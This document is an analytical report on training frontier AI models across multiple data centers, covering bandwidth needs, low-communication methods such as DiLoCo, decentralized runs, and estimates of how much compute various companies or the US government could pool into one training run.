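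The amounts of data differ greatly. The table shows what two sites would exchange while training a model of 72 billion parameters (weights) on a batch of 60 million tokens. The model has 80 layers, each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token, and each number is 16 bits.

| Method | What crosses the link | Data per batch | Exchanges in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results from every layer | 315 TB | At least 320 |
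| Pipeline parallelism | The output of layer 40, and its gradients on the way back | 2 TB | At least 2 |
| Data parallelism | The gradient for all weights | 0.14 TB | 1 |

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber. At that distance, the 320 exchanges of tensor parallelism would add at least 1.6 seconds of waiting to every batch, even with unlimited bandwidth. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism among chips connected by very fast local links.

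Pipeline parallelism is less demanding, but its traffic grows with the number of tokens in the batch, whereas a gradient is the same size for any batch. It can still work over long distances, especially for larger models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it passes on but quadruples its arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the company Pluralis Research has trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way, with the data between layers compressed up to a hundredfold.

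### One gradient over one link

The time needed for one exchange between two sites is:

transfer time = gradient size ÷ bandwidth + distance × 5 microseconds per kilometer

Suppose two sites with 50,000 H100s each train a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters but uses 288 billion of them for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 32 terabits. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a batch of 60 million tokens needs 1.04 × 10²⁰ operations. At 30 percent utilization, the 100,000 chips finish the batch in 1.7 seconds.

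An internet connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) would take 53 minutes to carry the gradient, and a 400 Gbps link would take 80 seconds. If the sites waited for the 400 Gbps link after every batch, they would spend only 2 percent of their time computing. To keep the wait below 5 percent of the computing time at a distance of 1,000 kilometers, they would need about 390 terabits per second (Tbps), nearly twice the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. One pair of fibers can carry about 51 Tbps, so eight pairs would be enough, and a standard cable on land contains 144. The sites would need less capacity if they sent the gradients of the last layers while still calculating those of the first.

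Faster sites need faster links because they finish each batch sooner. Larger batches give the network more time, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the accuracy of the gradient, so much of the computation is wasted.

The distance between sites only weakly limits a training run. In 2024 Epoch AI considered a fiber loop of 11,000 kilometers around the United States, where each update would spend 110 milliseconds in transit. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates. Bandwidth was a tighter limit, but a single 51.2 Tbps switch at each site would have supported a run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 300 days, about 60 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

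### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a much larger design, intended for a country where few places could supply several gigawatts to one campus. Epoch AI chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, from Illinois to Pennsylvania and Georgia. The plants stand idle much of the time, and each has about 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A developer would build a data center near each plant and connect the data centers in a ring of fiber.

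| Part of the plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Total facility power | 10 GW |
| Chips | 3.7 million GPUs in GB200 systems |
| Length of the ring | 4,800 km |
| Training run | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days at 30 percent utilization |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens, processed in 4.8 seconds |
| Gradient | about 1.15 million gigabits |
| Bandwidth between neighboring sites | 6,000 Tbps in each direction |
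| Time for one exchange | about 0.22 seconds |

The chips equal about 9.3 million H100e, or 28 to 36 percent of the capacity running worldwide in September 2026. Each site calculates a gradient from a share of the batch proportional to its computing power. The sites then pass partial sums around the ring in both directions until every site has the total. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometers, and sending the data takes another 190 milliseconds. If no exchange overlapped with computation, the run would take up to 5 days longer than on a single campus.

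Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion and the server racks $150 billion. The network estimate excludes the optical transceivers that send and receive the light. At 800 Gbps per channel, the ring would need about 345,000 of them. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion and bring the network to about $3.9 billion, still less than 2 percent of the total.

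The batch size is a more serious weakness. Epoch AI extrapolated the 1.1 billion tokens from a study of how the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were the limit here, the sites would have to finish each batch in 0.27 seconds to complete the run on time. A 0.22-second exchange between sites for each batch would nearly double the length of the run unless most of the exchange overlapped with computation. Even a single site would face other obstacles. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that three-month runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient with present technology.

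The power supply is also hypothetical. The 23 plants have a combined spare capacity of 10.03 gigawatts, so the plan would use nearly all of it. Epoch AI itself thinks these particular plants are unlikely to provide that much. They represent the power a company could find in the same regions.

Epoch AI concludes that a training run across several sites is technically feasible, but that companies will prefer large single campuses as long as they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, and crossing state lines requires more permits. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Epoch AI expects developers to spread out mainly when they want more than about 10 gigawatts, using sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

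### Exchanging weights less often

Google researchers introduced a different approach in 2023 with DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It is a form of data parallelism in which the sites do not exchange gradients after every batch. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps.
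3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. An outer update changes the starting weights by an amount based on the average, and every site receives the result.

With *M* sites and *H* inner steps, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/*M*) × the sum over all sites of (starting weights − weights after *H* steps)

If the sites only subtracted Δ from the starting weights, each would get the average of all the copies. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous outer updates into the next one and produces a much better model than plain averaging. With 100 inner steps, the sites exchange data a hundredth as often as in ordinary training.

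The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this harms models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters, trained with 20 tokens of text per parameter and 30 inner steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss (the error in predicting unseen text) was than with ordinary data parallelism.

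| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | no result |

The penalty shrank as models grew, which is encouraging for frontier training, but with four copies it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. The curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models predicted that the 10-billion-parameter model would do about 0.3 percent better than ordinary training, but it did 0.3 percent worse. They had tuned the smaller runs extensively but used predicted settings for the largest ones, so poor settings may explain the difference.

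Small changes in loss can represent a lot of computation. According to the same fitted curves, cutting the computation for ordinary training by about 20 percent would raise the loss by 1.1 percent, and cutting it by about 6 percent would raise the loss by 0.3 percent. Epoch AI interprets the results more pessimistically. It compares eight copies with a single copy trained by DiLoCo, which does slightly better than ordinary training, and finds that using eight copies has the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as one.

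### How much bandwidth this saves

Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95 percent of the time. For Llama 3, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, ordinary training needed 324 Gbps. DiLoCo needed 34 Gbps with 100 inner steps and 13 Gbps with 300. The required bandwidth falls by a smaller factor than the number of exchanges because each transfer comes in one burst, during which the chips have to wait.

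A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids most of this waiting. The sites divide the model into fragments and exchange one fragment at a time while training continues. They can also round each number to 4 bits before sending it. For the two sites with a 2-trillion-parameter model, exchanging weights every 100 steps would cut the required bandwidth from 390 Tbps to about 3.7 Tbps. Spreading the transfer over the whole interval would reduce it to 180 Gbps, and sending 4-bit numbers would reduce it further to about 46 Gbps. One 800 Gbps channel in a single pair of fibers has about 17 times that capacity.

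Sites using Streaming DiLoCo still have to keep pace with one another, so one failure can stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In its system, each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and sends fragments of its weights to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and then briefly for any others that are nearly ready. Learners that have processed more data count for more when the program combines the fragments. A failed learner catches up when it returns.

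The researchers trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens with eight learners. It averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks and 58.8 percent on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 percent for a model trained the ordinary way. After further training on instructions, the two models differed more. The model trained with eight learners scored lower on a knowledge test, 18.6 percent to 21.4, but higher on a mathematics test, 35.4 percent to 23.8.

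They also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed every 26 seconds. The chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Google's announcement gives 27 percent for ordinary training, but that is for a system that must stop completely after a failure. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

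In one test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing connections between data centers can provide. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. A frontier model would need considerably more bandwidth, as the 46 Gbps in the example suggests, and no published experiment has shown that model quality is maintained at that size.

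### The largest public run

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that train across their own data centers and communities that train over the internet. The communities publish more about their runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls the largest training run yet by collaborators around the world. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join or leave at any time. A program checked whether each contribution improved the model before accepting it, and a blockchain system handled the rewards.

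Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 weights, rounded to 2 bits each. It kept the smaller changes and added them to later rounds. This shrank each update from 288 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers to about 2 gigabytes, a factor of 146. Because the participants also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full gradients after every step.

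Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much, and some frontier runs since then have probably been larger. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent, but did better on some tests of common sense. Training across several sites can therefore produce a competent model, but the comparison is limited because LLaMA 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data.

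Fewer participants joined the run than Lidin and colleagues had planned for, so they extended the training schedule. The model stopped improving late in the run, and they had to reduce the size of the outer updates.

Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips. The largest active network it found in late 2025, run by Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, had about 1/300 the effective training speed of the largest data centers.

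### What the large companies have done

Large companies have trained much bigger models across several data centers, but they publish few details. Google reportedly did so for Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, though Epoch AI could not establish how far apart the buildings were. For Gemini 2.5, Google divided the batches among several buildings close together. Epoch AI infers from the model's likely training compute that the run used 2 to 20 groups of 8,960 TPUs, probably in two to four buildings.

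Google has since built much larger groups of linked campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a ranking by SemiAnalysis, which counts campuses joined by fast networks as single training clusters. Google's sites around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, were the top two. The Columbus group had more than 1 gigawatt of capacity, about half of it for AI. The campuses in each group are close enough that signals pass between them in well under a millisecond.

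When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had pretrained the model in several data centers at once. It did not explain how it had divided the work or how much the links between the sites slowed training.

There is less evidence for frontier runs across sites hundreds of kilometers apart. In 2025 Nvidia tested data parallelism on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about the same distance apart, with a dedicated network. According to Epoch AI, the company wants to use such links for large training runs across distant regions. At least one pair of very large sites therefore has the necessary hardware, but this doesn't mean that a company has trained a frontier model that way.

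### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Much of a reinforcement learning run consists of generating attempts, and the sites generating them do not need to communicate with one another. Each site downloads the current weights, generates text and sends it to the cluster that updates the model. The text takes up little space. Two billion tokens, enough for 100,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, come to about 8 gigabytes.

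Sending out new weights takes more bandwidth, but still far less than pretraining. At 8 bits each, the 2-trillion-parameter model's weights total 16 terabits. If the central cluster updated them every ten minutes, each site would need about 27 Gbps to download every version. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the sites keep generating attempts while new weights arrive, using a version of the model that is often two to five updates old.

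Prime Intellect, a company that organizes distributed training, used this method for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines across the internet generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. These machines used four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights, partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that the model could learn nothing from. If a frontier run had the same ratio, 80 percent of its chips could work at scattered sites. The remaining 20 percent would need a fast common network or one of the DiLoCo methods.

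The same company trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster, which suggests that a developer with enough chips in one place still prefers to train there. Epoch AI nevertheless sees that run as preparation for larger distributed ones, because it also used asynchronous reinforcement learning.

### Pooling the world's chips

A run using the whole world stock would have to combine many types of chip. Differences in speed alone are manageable. With ordinary data parallelism, developers can give slower sites smaller parts of the batch. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners, four with one generation of Google's TPUs and four with another. The slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation. When every learner waited for the others, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the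 time. With the decoupled method, the chips never stopped, and the model was about as good.

That result depended on the short wait for learners that were nearly ready. Without it, the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.0 to 25.7 percent. The experiment also used chips from a single designer, all running the same software, so it provides little evidence about combining Google's TPUs with Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's Trainiums.

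Each of these designers has its own software for turning a model into instructions for its chips. With tensor parallelism, chips of different makes would have to exchange partial results hundreds of times per batch through systems not designed to work together. DiLoCo requires much less compatibility, because each site can use its own software as long as all sites train the same model and exchange weights in a common format. AMD has shown that DiLoCo runs on its MI300 chips with Prime, the software framework Prime Intellect used on Nvidia H100s. A developer would still have to write and test a fast version of a frontier model for each type of chip, and small numerical differences between the versions could make the copies drift apart faster.

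Most large sites are not connected to one another by fiber links of hundreds or thousands of terabits per second, which matters most for ordinary data parallelism. Their owners could lay fiber and adapt their software during a pause, unless the pause also covered preparations for training. Without new fiber, the owners would have to rely on methods that work over existing connections but have not been tested at frontier scale.

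Chips that are only free at certain times could also contribute. Douillard and colleagues added extra learners for part of a run to simulate using spare capacity at night. Doubling the number of learners during those periods cut training time by 25 percent. Ordinary data parallelism gained nothing, because bringing in the extra chips and communicating with them took up the time saved. Data Center Richness predicts that such distributed capacity will supplement the largest clusters but not replace them.

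Adding more sites brings diminishing returns if each trains its own copy of the model. The five largest sites had about 5 million H100e in November 2026. By Epoch AI's estimate of the DiLoCo penalty, five copies would need 1.4 times as much computation as one, so the five sites would be worth about 3.7 million H100e at a single site. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, with roughly 15 million H100e, would be worth about 6 million, so three times as many chips would make the run only about 1.7 times as large. These estimates extrapolate from small models and at most eight copies, and the penalty may be lower for larger models.

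## How much of the stock one actor could commit to a run

Fiber and new training methods could connect sites with different owners, but someone would still have to persuade or compel those owners to give up their chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI could have put about 0.9 million H100e on one model by stopping all its other research. Google could perhaps have committed 1.6 million, the five largest American developers together 3 million, and the US government 5 to 6 million. These figures depend mostly on how much other work each would be willing to stop.

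### How OpenAI divides its chips

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that $1.8 billion of this went to inference and $5 billion to research and development, which includes training. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. OpenAI was spreading the cost of its research computing over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion that OpenAI had booked for 2024.

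The final training runs of released models cost about $500 million, or 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of those ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of about $390 million.

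A final training run uses a larger share of a company's chips while it lasts than of its annual budget. OpenAI's power capacity suggests it had roughly 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, so a run on 63,000 H100s would have used nearly a third of its fleet. Its spending suggests an average of about 400,000 H100e over the year, which would make the share about a sixth.

In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference. Half of its capacity at the end of that year was roughly 900,000 H100e.

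### Other developers

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these costs with the estimated cost of training the companies' models. Final runs took 22.6 percent of the R&D computing budget at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent, close to those of Z.ai and OpenAI.

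These percentages are shares of spending. The final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the operations, because chips used for experiments spend more time idle, for example between jobs or while researchers look for a bug.

Anthropic disclosed part of how it divides its computing when it filed to go public in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 27 percent of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least 66 percent, up from about 52 percent. Applying 52 and 66 percent to the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 gives 0.6 to 0.8 million for those uses. Anthropic does not say how much of this goes to final training runs.

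A developer can devote a larger share of its computing to R&D without making its final training runs larger. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading developer would eventually devote about 35 percent of its computing to experiments, 20 percent to generating training data, and 20 percent to training runs.

### What diverting chips would cost

Experiments are the cheapest work to stop because they bring in no immediate revenue. A developer needs some of them before a large run to test the planned settings on smaller models. Once the run has started, the developer could stop most of the others for three months, but this would delay later models.

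Taking chips from customers costs far more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, so each dollar of that computing supported almost $7 of revenue. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. A three-month run that used all the serving chips would have cost Anthropic about that much, but would have added only about 40 percent to the capacity it already had for research and internal use. Anthropic could have covered the loss with the $131.7 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but customers who left for a competitor might not have come back.

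Epoch AI notes that a developer may also be unable to move serving chips to research when a cloud company uses them to run the developer's models for its own customers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic's models.

If more chips are available, renting them is cheaper than turning customers away. In August 2025, a three-year rental cost $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GPU in a GB200 system, according to SemiAnalysis' survey. Both work out at about $1.30 per H100e-hour. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which would bring the rate to $1.70. At that rate, a million H100e would cost $3.7 billion for 90 days. But this is a three-year rate, so a developer renting for only 90 days would pay more, and suppliers might not have that many chips free.

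### The Colossus 1 lease

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows how quickly a large site can change hands. Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026, that it would take over all of the site's capacity within the month, and Epoch AI assumes it was using the chips by June 1. If so, the use of 276,000 H100e passed from one developer to a direct competitor in less than four weeks.

SpaceX could spare Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had problems with latency and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centers. SpaceX was already training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to its share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

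Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that the two companies have filed. In June the price was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at both sites. Colossus 1 has 220,000 to 230,000 of these. If the other 100,000 or so were Blackwells at Colossus 2, the lease covered about 530,000 H100e, and Anthropic was paying around $3.20 per H100e-hour. That is nearly twice the $1.70 estimated above. (It also means that SpaceXAI kept closer to 0.9 million H100e than the 1.1 million left after subtracting only Colossus 1.)

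Anthropic paid this much because it was short of capacity for customers. *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*, in The Decoder, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was on track for 80-fold. xAI announced that the chips would serve subscribers to Claude's paid plans. The Decoder also reported that, as part of the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, and let its largest API customers send five times as many tokens per minute to its Opus models. To use the leased chips for a training run, Anthropic would have had to withdraw those increases or find the capacity elsewhere.

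Ending the lease takes much longer than starting it. Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, so SpaceX could have had its chips back by early November. In October, Anthropic reported two larger agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Unless Anthropic agrees, SpaceX now cannot reclaim the capacity before April 2027 under the first or the end of May 2027 under the second.

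### Google and Meta

A parent company can take chips from its other businesses without signing a lease. Google had the most to redirect. Epoch AI's median estimates divide its running chips at the end of 2025 as follows:

| Use | H100e |
|---|---|
| Outside customers of Google's cloud | 1.11 million |
| Gemini models for businesses | 0.60 million |
| Google DeepMind's research and consumer products | 0.97 million |
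| Advertising, search and other products | 0.74 million |
| Total | 3.42 million |

The outside customers have contracts. Anthropic alone has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google between April 2026 and July 2033. It can leave only if Google commits a material breach and fails to remedy it. Taking back the TPUs would probably count as a material breach.

That leaves 2.31 million H100e for Google's own work. If half of DeepMind's total went to research, as at OpenAI, Google could commit 0.79 million without taking chips from any product. Adding half of the remaining 1.52 million would bring the run to about 1.6 million. The research share could be higher. Google's parent company spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mostly covers shared AI research, and Epoch AI estimates from this that DeepMind used something like a million H100e for R&D. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind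 training takes about 40 percent of Google's capacity, which would be 1.4 million.

The same rule gives about 1.2 million H100e for Meta, but Meta would have good reason not to commit that many. Its recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements, used about 0.83 million H100e and support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Renting replacements for half of those chips for 90 days would cost about $1.5 billion at $1.70 per H100e-hour. Advertising brings in about $49 billion over the same period, so renting would be cheaper if diverting the chips to training reduced that revenue by more than about 3 percent.

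### A consortium of laboratories

The five largest American developers had 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If each used half of its capacity for R&D, they could have committed 3.1 million to a joint run without taking any from customers. That is 3.5 times what OpenAI could have committed alone. Anthropic's split suggests that half is a reasonable guess, but there are no firm figures for the other three.

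The group would have to make Trainiums, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs work together. A consortium of OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI would avoid most of this problem because all three rely mainly on Nvidia chips, but it would have only about 1.7 million H100e for the run.

The Colossus 1 lease shows that competitors will sell each other computing capacity. A joint run would require a larger commitment, because each company would have to postpone its own next model and share the new one with its competitors.

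### A US national project

A government could order companies to pool their chips or pay for new ones. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could achieve by the end of 2027 if it did both. It considers spending on the scale of the Apollo program, which at its peak took 0.8 percent of the country's economic output. The same share of output in 2025 would be about $244 billion a year.

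The first of two estimates of the training run's size assumes that the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. It also assumes that the computing speed a dollar buys would start at the H100's level and improve by 30 percent a year. A 100-day run at 40 percent utilization would then use 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

For their second method, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gave about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. They calculated that these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At the 40 percent utilization used in their first method, the figure would be 1.8 × 10²⁹. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹, about 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

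Their estimate of the power needed, 7.4 gigawatts, is probably too low. They started from the rated power of an H100 server, assumed that efficiency would improve by 40 percent a year, and added 10 percent for cooling and other building loads. They then multiplied the result by the 40 percent utilization. But chips still draw power while they wait for data, and a site needs enough electricity to run its servers at full load. Without that multiplication, their estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts. GB200 systems, at about 1,210 H100e per megawatt, would need 22 gigawatts for the servers and network equipment alone.

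This weakens Berg and Ho's argument that electricity would not hold the project back. They cited the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that companies planned to install in 2027, which would cover their own estimate but less than half of 18.5 gigawatts. The government could also take electricity from existing plants under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct industrial resources to national defense. Finding enough electricity would be easier if the run were spread over many sites, instead of placed at a single site as Berg and Ho assumed.

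The supply of chips has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. By September 2026, chip designers had sold about 42 million H100e worldwide. If American companies still owned at least 79 percent, they had at least 33 million, more than Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. Part of the difference is that their projection left out Google's and Amazon's chips. Money is also less of an obstacle than they assumed, because worldwide private investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, four times the Apollo-scale budget. A government would therefore contribute mainly through its power to make companies pool their chips. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

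They left out most of the difficulties of obtaining the chips. Many chips belong to one company and are used by another, so the government would have to override both. Some are in other countries, whose governments could object. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, might provide the political reason for such a project but would also cut off new supplies. The project would also need time for trial runs. Berg and Ho suggest that such preparations partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer than OpenAI had expected.

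Even with full legal authority, a government would probably leave some chips for cloud customers and everyday services. If it had taken half of the running chips that American companies owned at the end of 2025, it would have had 4.7 to 6.3 million H100e, depending on how long new chips take to install.

### Capacity by actor

The table lists these estimates for the end of 2025 and for September 2026, with the later figures scaled up by 2.1, the factor by which the world's running stock grew over those nine months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity has probably grown faster, since in May 2026 Epoch AI expected it to roughly quadruple over the year. At that rate, OpenAI would have had about 2.5 million H100e for research in September, compared with 1.8 million in the table. Every entry except an ordinary OpenAI run is larger than the largest single site at the time, so those runs would have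 to span several sites.

| Actor | End of 2025 (H100e) | September 2026 (H100e) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary final run | 0.3–0.6 million | 0.6–1.2 million | The run gets a sixth to a third of all OpenAI's chips, as GPT-4.5 did |
| OpenAI, other research stopped | 0.9 million | 1.8 million | R&D has half of the chips, and all of them go to the run |
| Anthropic, other research stopped | 0.6–0.8 million | 1.3–1.6 million | The run gets all chips not serving customers, including those for internal use |
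| Meta | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | The run gets half of the frontier laboratory's chips and half of the rest |
| Google | 1.6 million | 3.3 million | The run gets half of DeepMind's chips and half of the rest, but none from outside cloud customers |
| Five American developers together | 3.1 million | 6.4 million | Each developer contributes half of its chips |
| US government, existing chips | 4.7–6.3 million | 10–13 million | The government takes half of the running chips that American companies own, 79 percent of the world's |
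| US national project | | 27 million (end of 2027) | Berg and Ho's projection of Nvidia sales to American companies, with all the chips pooled |

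## How many operations one run could use

One H100e running for 100 days at 30 percent of its 8-bit peak performs about 5.1 × 10²¹ operations. At that rate, the 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2 in September 2026 could complete a training run of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Twenty million H100e, the number chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, could complete a run of about 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest run with a public estimate took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Batch sizes and the movement of data between chips limit how many chips one run can use efficiently, but the published thresholds for these limits are above what any single site could reach in 100 days.

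### Utilization and number format

The table shows how the size of a run changes with utilization, always measured against the 8-bit peak, and with duration.

| H100e | Example | 20%, 100 days | 30%, 100 days | 40%, 100 days | 30%, 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.1 million | Colossus 2, September 2026 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
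| 3.3 million | What Google could commit, September 2026 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 6.4 million | Five American developers together, September 2026 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 4.4 × 10²⁸ | 8.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 20 million | World sales through 2025 | 6.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |

Few developers publish enough to calculate their utilization, but Meta did for Llama 3.1, its 405-billion-parameter model of 2024. According to Epoch AI, the run took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At their 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, those chips could have performed 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so Meta's utilization was 41 percent. Measured against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, it was 20 percent.

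CoreWeave's *Why Distributed Training Fails at Scale* gives 35 to 45 percent as the usual utilization in large runs, without specifying the peak used. Llama's 41 percent falls within that range, so the percentages are probably relative to the 16-bit peak. On that basis, 1.1 million H100e could perform 3.3 to 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Using the 8-bit peak instead would give 6.6 to 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

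Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles the peak speed, but the actual speed usually rises by less because some calculations still need more precise numbers. If Meta's chips had run 1.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, they would have reached 30 percent of the 8-bit peak. I therefore consider 30 percent a reasonable central value, though no frontier developer has confirmed it. Blackwell chips also do 4-bit arithmetic at twice their 8-bit speed. A run that used 4-bit arithmetic throughout could perform up to twice as many operations as the table shows, but each would be less precise, so the totals would not be comparable.

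An estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site provides a check on the formula. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 23 runs would take 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The site had about 370,000 H100e at the time, for which the formula's 30 percent assumption gives 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, or 26 percent more. Lee's figure is lower because he used 16-bit speeds. It equals nearly half of the 16-bit peak, or 24 percent of the 8-bit peak.

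### How long a run lasts

A developer could in principle make up for a small cluster with a very long run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. But few runs have lasted longer than a few months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

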